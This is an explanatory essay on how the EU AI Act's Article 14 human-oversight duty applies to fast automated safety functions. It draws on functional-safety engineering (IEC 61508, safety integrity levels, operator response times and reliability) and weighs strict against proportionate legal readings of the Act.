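# Human oversight under the EU AI Act and automated safety functions

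## Safety functions, human oversight and the products the Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14 requires AI systems in the Act's high-risk class to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including by overriding or stopping them. Safety engineers, by contrast, usually automate a protective action when harm can occur faster than a person can react, and they design it to work without human help. Both approaches are relevant when an AI system performs the protective action.

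Automatic emergency braking in cars is an everyday example of an automated safety function. Sensors detect a pedestrian stepping into the road, software predicts a collision, and the car brakes in a fraction of a second, often before the driver has reacted. Making the car wait for the driver's consent would remove most of the benefit. But the software can be wrong, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle can cause a collision. European law requires that a person be able to oversee and override high-risk AI, and a person can hardly do either in a fraction of a second. How far the need for fast automatic action conflicts with the requirement for human oversight depends on what each covers, and explaining that requires a few engineering and legal terms.

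### A blade under a cover

*Functional safety and IEC 61508*, a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), explains the engineering terms using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator lifts the cover to clean the blade. The moving blade is the hazard, the potential source of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and *Article 3* of the AI Act defines the word in the same way. On this machine the harm could be a bruise or an amputated hand, and it becomes more likely the more often an operator lifts the cover, which may be many times a day or less than once a month.

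An interlock protects the operator by cutting power to the motor and applying a brake when the cover is lifted. This is a safety function, which is an action a system performs to prevent or reduce a specific risk of harm. IEC specifies that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second.

The machine is then in a safe state, a condition in which the risk from the hazard is acceptably low. For a machine with blades, the safe state is "switched off", but this is not true of all machines. IEC's list of safety-related systems also includes the fly-by-wire controls of an aircraft and the dynamic positioning that controls a ship's movement near an offshore installation, and cutting the power to either of those would create danger.

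Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm, if nothing intervenes. On the blade machine it runs from the moment the cover opens over a turning blade to the moment fingers touch the blade. Any protection has to fit inside it:

detection time + decision time + action time < process safety time

For the interlock, the first two terms are close to zero and the third is at most one second. If fingers take 1.2 seconds to reach the blade, the interlock is fast enough. A colleague with a stop button would have 0.2 seconds to notice the open cover and press the button, because the brake takes one second whoever triggers it.

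### Functional safety and its standards

IEC defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. One example is a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation on the same windings protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety. IEC treats functional safety as only one way of dealing with hazards and puts removing or reducing them through design first.

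IEC 61508 is the general standard for the field. It covers safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out in any industry, from the first concept through hazard analysis, design, operation and modification to decommissioning. Committees in particular industries adapt it to their own products and vocabulary, as in IEC 62061 for machinery control systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

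Under IEC 61508, before designing a system, a developer uses a hazard analysis to determine what the safety function must do and a risk assessment to determine how reliably it must work when needed. The standard divides the required reliability into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. Each higher level brings stricter engineering requirements and a lower tolerated likelihood of dangerous failure. In its example, IEC assigns the blade interlock SIL 2. If one system performs several safety functions with different levels, the highest level applies to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent of each other.

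The level applies to the complete chain rather than to any single part. For the blade machine, the chain includes the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake. IEC also counts "any critical actions of a human operator" as part of such a system. This matters for human oversight because a designer who makes a safety function depend on a person has to account for that person's reliability as well as that of the switch and the brake.

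In 2004, the IEC acknowledged that it is impossible in practice to determine every failure mode of a complex programmable system or to test all its possible behaviour. It was writing about conventional software. The difficulty is greater with a trained neural network, whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line, which is one reason to want a person who can step in.

### What makes an AI system high-risk

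The blade interlock is not an AI system, because a switch under a cover does not infer anything. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. If the manufacturer replaced the switch with a camera and a trained model that recognises hands near the blade, an AI system would perform the same safety function.

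The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. The provider builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For an AI system in a surgical robot, the provider would typically be the manufacturer and the deployer the hospital. The overseer is the natural person who oversees the system, perhaps the surgeon. A patient who wears an automated insulin pump at home is not a deployer, because the use is personal.

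An overseer is in the loop if the system produces no output without their contribution, as when a machine starts only after an operator confirms. They are on the loop if the system acts without them but they can correct or stop it, as a driver can with a car that steers itself within a lane.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first depends on the European product laws listed in Annex I, which cover lifts, medical devices, vehicles and many other products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks compliance. Manufacturers can sometimes avoid the outside check by applying official standards, but the system is still classified as high-risk.

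The second route is a list of uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. Much of the difficulty with safety functions arises because Article 14 has to work both for a loan officer who has a day to reconsider a score and for an engineer whose shutdown system has seconds to act.

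### Safety components since July 2026

Most AI systems that perform safety functions in products enter the high-risk class as safety components, so a lot rests on that definition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. The definition has two limbs, and a component of a product or of an AI system needs to satisfy only one:

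- It fulfils a safety function, which under the amended text means that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Both parts of the definition existed before July. The legislators added the explanation of "safety function" to the first because they thought the old wording risked covering too many systems. Recital 7, in the explanatory preamble, makes the provider's stated purpose decisive. Under that recital, an AI system does not perform a safety function if it is intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

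That list includes "automation", and every safety function discussed here is automated. But the exclusion applies only where something is intended "solely" for the listed purposes. Emergency braking is automatic, but its purpose is to prevent or soften a collision, so it stays within the first limb.

The new Article 6(1a) puts a similar exclusion into the binding text for systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of such functions. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, so a provider cannot avoid that classification by describing a dangerous system as a convenience. The definition of a safety component also protects property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether a convenience function counts as a safety component if its failure could ruin goods but hurt nobody.

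The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how the limbs of the definition apply to real products. The Commission issued them for consultation in May, before the amendment, and they quote the older definition. Their interpretation of "safety function" is nearly the same as the one legislators later adopted, and the second limb did not change, so the examples should still apply.

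A vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop meets the first part of the definition of a safety component. Lane assistance in a car may meet the second part, even if the provider sells it to improve the driving experience, because it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision. In a household gas appliance, an AI system that tunes combustion for efficiency is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave a room cold or increase the bill.

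In the draft, the European Commission counts false negatives, false positives and errors of timing or latency as possible failures. A braking system that recognises a pedestrian correctly but half a second too late has therefore failed. The Commission also treats real-time supervision of another safety function as a safety function itself. A provider who adds an AI monitor to compensate for the limits of human attention has therefore probably added a second safety component, which may need its own oversight.

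### How Article 14 reaches each product

Article 14 does not apply to every high-risk system. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws are subject to the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products under Section B laws, and Article 14 is not one of them, so sector legislation has to include its content. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

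| Product | Route from Article 14 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Direct (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Delegated acts of the Commission under the Machinery Regulation (Section B) | Acts to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | Type-approval rules that must take the requirements into account (Section B) | No date for the rules; the duty has applied since 27 July 2026 |
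| Standalone high-risk systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure | Direct (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |

The indirect route is stricter for machinery than for vehicles. For machinery, the Commission must ensure that its delegated acts reflect the relevant requirements and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. For vehicles, Article 109 requires it only to take the requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The Commission could therefore probably justify a larger departure from Article 14 for a car than for an industrial robot. In the opening example of emergency braking, the Act's text on oversight does not bind the manufacturer directly.

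The direct route for medical devices may also narrow. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to adopt delegated acts specifying where providers can set aside or reduce individual requirements of the Act because the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. Article 14 is one of the requirements that can be limited in this way. The overall level of protection must not fall, so a manufacturer would need to point to equivalent oversight rules in the medical device legislation.

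Some high-risk systems sold after these dates will also not have to comply. Under the amended transitional rule, whether a system must comply depends on when the first unit of its type and model lawfully reached the EU market. If a company sells the first unit of a surgical system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Medical equipment can stay in production for many years, so hospitals may be buying devices designed without regard to Article 14 well into the 2030s. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

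The dates in the table are later than the original ones, mainly because of a shortage of technical standards. The Act presumes that a high-risk system built to an official harmonised standard complies with the requirements that standard covers, so providers had been waiting for the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, still lists both 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still gave the December date on 24 November for a related duty of deployers. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development, which leaves providers without an official technical description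 of effective oversight for a fast safety function.

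## Why safety engineers take people out of time-critical loops

The engineering case for letting a fast safety function act without waiting for a person has three premises:

1. Some hazards develop faster than a person can notice, decide and act.
2. People respond less reliably than many safety functions need to.
3. A person who can block a safety function adds a way for it to fail.

Much of the evidence comes from chemical plants, fuel depots and nuclear power stations, where operators have responded to alarms for decades and regulators have had to quantify how quickly and reliably they do so.

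### How long a response takes

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. British regulators and fuel companies formed the Process Safety Leadership Group in response. Its 2009 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, divides an operator's response to an alarm into four tasks: observing it, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do, and acting.

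The operator has to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and act before the point of no return. The time available is somewhat less than the process safety time, because the alarm sounds only after the deviation has begun. Observing is quick if somebody is in the room and other alarms do not hide the one that matters. Diagnosis and planning take longer if the operator has never met the situation, which is likely on a well-run site. Acting may mean clicking to close a valve, or radioing a colleague who has to cross the site and close it by hand.

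Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, calculated how long operators have to respond to alarms in a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical. They divided the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate at which the process approaches that limit. One compressor normally discharges gas at 62°C, has an alarm at 80°C and tolerates 120°C. If a cooling failure raised the temperature by, say, 8°C a minute, the operator would have five minutes to respond.

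Akintoye and Harrow then simulated three faults: lost cooling at that compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column, and a falling liquid level at the column's base. They took 20 to 30 minutes as the minimum time an operator needs to respond, based on EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. Each fault left the operator much less time than that, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection against any of the three.

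Some practitioners accept shorter times. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) asks for more than five minutes if the operator can respond entirely from the control room and more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant. Bridges also wants the response to take up no more than half of the process safety time, which must therefore be at least ten minutes in the first case and twenty in the second.

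Nuclear regulators are stricter. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, and that nobody should need to intervene for about 30 minutes. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the operator receives the indication, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the initiating event. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

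The 30-minute figure is a design principle, and ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rationale is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event starts, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. ONR allows exceptions. For example, a crane driver may get credit for a much faster response, because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop.

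The time argument is strong when a person must first work out what is happening. If the hazard takes seconds, it makes no difference whether the proper minimum is five minutes or thirty. As the crane driver shows, the argument is weaker for a person who is already in control and has one simple thing to do, such as a driver with a foot near the brake. Even that person needs some time, though, and nobody could act in the 0.2 seconds that the blade machine has to spare.

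### How reliably a person responds

Even with enough time, a person may fail to respond correctly. For safety functions needed no more than about once a year, IEC 61508 expresses safety integrity levels as probabilities of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function does not work when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
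| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The standard uses dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often. That measure applies to the blade interlock if operators lift the cover many times a day.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that when a well-designed system depends on an operator, the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one time in a hundred.

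British guidance is not quite consistent about the highest safety integrity level (SIL) that a function with an operator in it can reach. HSE's page, written while parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, allows for alarm systems at SIL 1 or SIL 2. The Process Safety Leadership Group holds that nobody can claim SIL 2 or higher for a function that includes an operator's response. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims a failure probability below 0.1 for an alarm and its operator must treat the two together as a safety instrumented system, with all the engineering duties this brings.

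Suppose that a storage tank would overflow once every ten years if nothing intervened, a demand rate of 0.1 a year. The company tolerates an overflow once in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year. The required failure probability is then:

0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, which is SIL 2

With only an alarm and an operator, the overflow rate is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

That is one overflow a century, fifty times too many. HSE's best case for an operator, 0.01, would still give five times too many.

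An operator can still be useful as an additional layer. If the alarm and the operator cut the rate to 0.01 a year, an automatic function behind them can have a failure probability as high as 0.02, which requires SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. The company can claim this reduction only if the two layers are independent, so they cannot share a sensor or a valve. Under the simplest rule, the company also cannot claim credit for an operator catching an overflow that the operator's own mistake started.

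Bridges adds that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down a healthy process, an advantage these calculations leave out.

### Where the human figures come from

Figures for human reliability rest on weaker evidence than the similar-looking figures for equipment. For a simple device that engineers test periodically, the average failure probability is the rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by half the test interval. A switch that fails unnoticed once in 50 years and is tested yearly has an average failure probability of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. No comparable formula exists for a person, who may respond well in a test and badly the next night.

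Analysts usually start from a generic error probability for the type of task and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure, confusing labels or inexperience. Chambers, who worked at HSE's laboratory, was in the group that assessed the fuel storage industry's risk studies after Buncefield. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports that companies rarely analysed the operator's task in detail, took data from situations unlike their own, and tended to be optimistic about operators' reliability. Chambers also noted that it is hard to show that operators remain as reliable as first estimated.

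Some widely quoted numbers are assumptions. In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered in 1982 whether to automate more of reactor operators' safety actions. It assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The early failure rate is a tenth of HSE's typical one. The NRC warned that a more rigorous analysis could shift its assessment of costs and benefits by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction.

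In 2000 the NRC closed the question without adding any requirement. It judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures, together with individual examinations of the plants, had dealt with the concern. It did not order wider automation, although it had assumed that machines were a hundred times more reliable than stressed operators.

Bridges prefers to measure operators' reliability through drills. Each operator practises the response to each critical alarm, perhaps once a year, and the site records how often they succeed in time. If operators complete 29 drills without a failure, the site can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.1, provided the drills resemble real events. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.002, the site would need about 1,500 drills without a failure, which would take ten operators 150 years at one drill each a year.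 Real events also come without warning, so drills probably overstate the operators' reliability.

The exact figure for the operator is therefore doubtful, but the conclusion about the storage tank does not depend on it. To do the job alone, an operator would have to be fifty times better than HSE's typical figure, and no site could collect enough evidence to show that an operator was that good.

### The person left to monitor

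When a machine performs the safety function, designers often leave a person to watch it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this job is harder than it sounds. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. But manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it.

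The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge described operators of manual plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm in an automatically controlled plant has had no such preparation and must make decisions with minimal information.

Constant watching does not solve this. Bainbridge, citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

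A person cannot verify in real time that a computer is deciding correctly if engineers installed it because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can. Bainbridge thought the operator could at best judge whether the results seemed acceptable, and called checking the decisions an impossible task if the computer was used because human judgement was inadequate.

Bainbridge agreed with the safety engineers that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, frequent practice on a realistic simulator can train operators to react quickly and almost automatically, which gives them more time to deal with the problem. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most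 spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the real system.

Technology has since become faster and more reliable, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review thirty years later, found that the ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. This is awkward for human oversight, because an overseer who has seen a system work correctly for a year is probably less able to catch its first serious error than they were on the day they started.

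### What happens when a person can block the function

The storage tank also shows how much the operator's role relative to the automatic function matters. Suppose the function has a failure probability of 0.002, the operator fails one time in ten, and their failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Failure probability | Overflows a year | Compared with the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 times |
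| Function alone | 0.002 | 0.0002 | Equal |
| Function acts only after the operator confirms | 0.102 | 0.0102 | 51 times |
| Function acts by itself, but the operator wrongly blocks 1 in 100 real demands | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 6 times |
| Either the function or the operator can stop the flow | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | One tenth |

Requiring the operator to confirm is slightly worse than having no automatic function, because the operator and the function must both work. Letting the operator block the function does less harm, but wrongly blocking even one real demand in a hundred takes the function out of SIL 2. If the company bought a better function with a failure probability of 0.001, the operator could wrongly block no more than about one real demand in a thousand. Letting the operator trigger the function as well makes the tank safer.

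Nuclear practice follows the same pattern. Under ONR's principles, operators should not be able to switch off or turn down a safety system while a protection signal still calls for it and it is responding correctly. They should be able to start it manually if they notice a problem before it is detected automatically. If the system fails to work properly, the design should not prevent them from stepping in, even within the first 30 minutes.

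The table counts only real demands, so it leaves out the cases in which a function acts when it should not. Those are the cases in which a power to block the function helps. ONR's principle concerns a *correct* safety action, so it works best where engineers can be confident that when a function acts, it acts correctly.

### What the argument takes for granted

The three premises imply that the function should act without waiting for a person. According to *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, engineers who allocate work begin by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, they have to divide the tasks between people and machines. Whether automation is achievable depends on three conditions that the tank and the blade machine meet easily.

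The first is that somebody has specified the hazard. Engineers can build a function that prevents overfilling because overfilling is well understood. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation for tasks where people are physically too slow, such as preventing cascading failures in an electricity grid, provided that the design assures functional safety. They doubt that automation can cope with crises that nobody modelled, because an AI system may then fail to act or behave erratically. They would keep human judgement for those crises, although they note that stress and overload impair it. If a novel hazard develops in milliseconds, probably neither automation nor human judgement will cope with it.

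An automated safety function also needs a known safe state. The tank is safe once the flow stops, and the crane is safe once it stops moving. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, which excludes an aircraft in flight. When the safe action depends on the situation, the function has to select among several actions and can select the wrong one.

Finally, someone must have shown that the function is reliable. The claim that the machine is fifty times better than the operator depends on the 0.002 figure, and is unsupported if the true figure is unknown. Buncefield already had automatic protection, but it failed. Akintoye and Harrow recount that a faulty level sensor kept the alarm from sounding, and an independent safety switch that should have shut off the flow then failed as well.

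### Learned components and the unfinished standards

Machine learning makes reliability much harder to demonstrate. Functional safety standards deal with software faults mainly by prescribing development measures according to the SIL. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that this approach can hardly be applied to machine learning. A reviewer can check conventional code against its specification, but often nobody can write a full specification for a trained network, for example of what a pedestrian looks like. Adler and Klaes instead propose assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough.

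Testing can fill part of the gap. A developer can run 1,500 trials on a vision system far more easily than on a control-room crew. But the results hold only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, which is hard to confirm when weather, clothing and streets vary so widely.

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI used in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used as a tool to develop safety functions.

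The report also sorts AI systems into six usage levels by how directly they affect safety. The levels range from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. The developer then determines a technology class, which depends on whether existing functional safety standards can apply to the AI technique.

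*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to hydrogen leaks. An AI system predicts how the gas will spread and shows the operators its prediction, while a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. The designers put their AI at level D. The shutdown still works if the prediction is wrong, so the plant's safety doesn't depend on the AI or on the operators who use its advice.

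A stricter successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part in May 2024. The third reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Neither document has so far given manufacturers a figure for how much human intervention reduces risk. The scope ISO/IEC proposed for the guidance part lists the same three uses of AI and names conventional safety functions, but not human intervention, as a way to make an AI system safe. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, for the transfer of control between machine and person. A manufacturer who wants to count on an overseer to reduce risk would probably have to rely on general practice and claim no better than 0.1.

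When a learned component may be unreliable and a hazard develops in two seconds, a human overseer would react too late, so engineers add a second automatic layer that does not depend on learning. This works well for pressure, temperature or tank level, which a simple sensor can measure. It works less well for emergency braking, because a simple sensor can detect an obstacle but cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian about to step into the road from one waiting at the kerb.

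## What Article 14 requires, and whether it demands intervention in real time

Article 14 still requires human oversight when a system has a second automatic layer. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, never mentions "real time". Whether a person must be able to intervene while a safety function is acting depends on a few qualifying phrases, and there are good arguments for both strict and flexible readings of them.

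### The wording of Article 14

Article 14(1) obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The Act does not define "effectively", and the phrase about time is ambiguous. A protective device in an electricity grid may be in service for fifteen years, while each of its actions lasts a tenth of a second. An engineer who reviews those actions the next morning oversees the device during its period of use, but not while it is acting. "Natural persons" clearly means human beings, so a provider cannot meet Article 14 just by having a second AI system watch the first.

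Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters especially where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The feasibility condition applies only to built-in measures, so if the provider cannot build a measure in, the text still requires one that the deployer can carry out.

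Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
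- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" come before the list, so they qualify all five abilities. Points (d) and (e) also contain alternatives joined by "or". If the provider may choose which to offer, letting the overseer reverse an output afterwards is enough for point (d). On a stricter reading, "or" leaves the choice to the overseer, who must have every option available.

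### Recital 73, Article 9 and Article 26

Recital 73, which is not binding, explains the purpose of Article 14. It describes mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", or stop a system that does not perform as intended. It also mentions, "where appropriate", built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. Whether these constraints can count as oversight in their own right is a separate question.

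Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The IEC's guide to functional safety also puts design first. Article 9(5) does not specify where human oversight belongs in this order, but a power to intervene looks most like a control measure for risks that remain after design.

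Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This last duty matters for fast safety functions because the deployer's decision about whether to suspend use takes hours or days.

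Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find gaps in this division of work. Deployers do not know how many qualified people they need or whether they may outsource oversight. They also depend on the provider's work. For example, a grid operator with excellent staff cannot safely take a protection system out of service if the provider never designed a way to do so.

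### The case for a strict reading

On the strict reading, a person must be able to intervene in or stop every high-risk system while it runs. One argument for this reading is that paragraph 1 has no proportionality clause. According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Parliament wanted that paragraph to require effective oversight only in proportion to a system's risks. In the final negotiations, the qualification moved to paragraphs 3 and 4. A strict reader can conclude that providers may choose their means but must always provide effective oversight.

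The drafting history of the stop button supports this reading even more strongly. Parliament's 2023 text included an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or impair performance, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. A manufacturer of emergency brakes or grid protection would want almost exactly this exception, but the final Act does not contain it. Griesel and Matschak find the deletion impossible to understand because they think human intervention would be neither possible nor desirable in some areas. But a court could take the deletion as evidence that the legislators considered the exception and rejected it.

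The reference to "level of autonomy" can support the same conclusion. Griesel and Matschak suggest that oversight requirements would have to increase with the degree of automation. A safety function that acts alone would then need more oversight than a system that only gives advice. They also expect the requirements to be demanding in general, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

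There is also the practical problem that the provider is the first to judge what is proportionate, and it saves money if it decides that little is required. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act does not explain "appropriate", "proportionate" or "context", and doubt that such a flexible rule suits high-risk systems. An authority can check for a stop function more easily than it can assess a provider's argument for leaving one out.

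Article 14 does not make clear, however, what a person must be able to stop. An action-by-action version of the strict reading would require the overseer to be able to block each braking manoeuvre or each disconnection of a power line, while a system-level version would require only the ability to switch off the braking or protection system. Point (e) fits the system-level version because it refers to interrupting "the system". Point (d) is better evidence for the action-by-action version because it refers to "output" and "any particular situation".

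### The case for a proportionate reading

On the proportionate reading, the five abilities apply only so far as they reduce risk. The main argument for this reading is that a power to intervene that causes more harm than it prevents defeats the purpose of oversight set out in paragraph 2. In the storage tank example, an operator who wrongly blocked one real demand in a hundred made overflows six times as frequent.

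The safe-state condition supports the same conclusion. The Commission's 2021 proposal required a stop function without this condition, and critics objected that switching a system off can be dangerous. Griesel and Matschak give the example of AI that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation. The legislators responded by requiring a halt in a safe state, so they did not regard stopping as good in itself.

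Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. It bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The legislators made human confirmation an explicit requirement here but wrote nothing similar for safety components. This is a strong argument that safety components don't need human confirmation before they act. It is a weaker argument against requiring a stop function, since a system can act without confirmation and still have a stop button.

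Earlier policy documents also favour flexibility. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, considered human intervention in every decision cycle to be in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It thought that more intensive testing could compensate for weaker oversight. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission listed several forms of oversight, as Griesel and Matschak recount:

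- A person reviews the output before it takes effect.
- The output takes effect at once, and a person can review and revise it later.
- A person monitors the system in operation and can intervene or disable it in real time.
- The designers impose operational constraints on the system.

Real-time intervention was thus one option among several. Johann Laux, a legal scholar whom Griesel and Matschak cite, similarly distinguishes between decisions that depend on a person's judgement and human involvement through later reviews and audits. The drafting of point (a) shows the same flexibility. The Commission first wanted overseers to understand a system "fully", but the final text requires them to understand its relevant capacities and limitations "properly". Griesel and Matschak, following the legal scholar Lena Enqvist, link this softening to the fact that fully understanding autonomous systems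 is hardly feasible.

The deleted exception remains a difficulty for the proportionate reading. Parliament's text contained both the exception and the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so Parliament presumably thought the exception added something. This weakens the reply that those words make a special exception unnecessary. Supporters of the reading can better reply that the exception was too broad, because it would have applied whenever a stop impaired performance, even if nobody was in danger. The negotiators may have objected mainly to that.

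Griesel and Matschak conclude that the Act leaves open whether oversight must always happen in real time or whether this depends on the system. For individual actions, the second reading seems stronger. Article 14 never mentions speed, and its stated aim is to reduce risk, so it probably wasn't meant to prohibit fast AI safety functions. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as allowing fully automated operation in critical infrastructure, as long as people can oversee how the system functions. The case against requiring a system-level stop is much weaker. Operators don't have to take a system out of service within the process safety time, and the legislators kept the stop function after removing the exception to it.

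### What the authorities have said

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so courts have had no breach of Article 14 to judge. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, providers have to rely on non-binding guidance.

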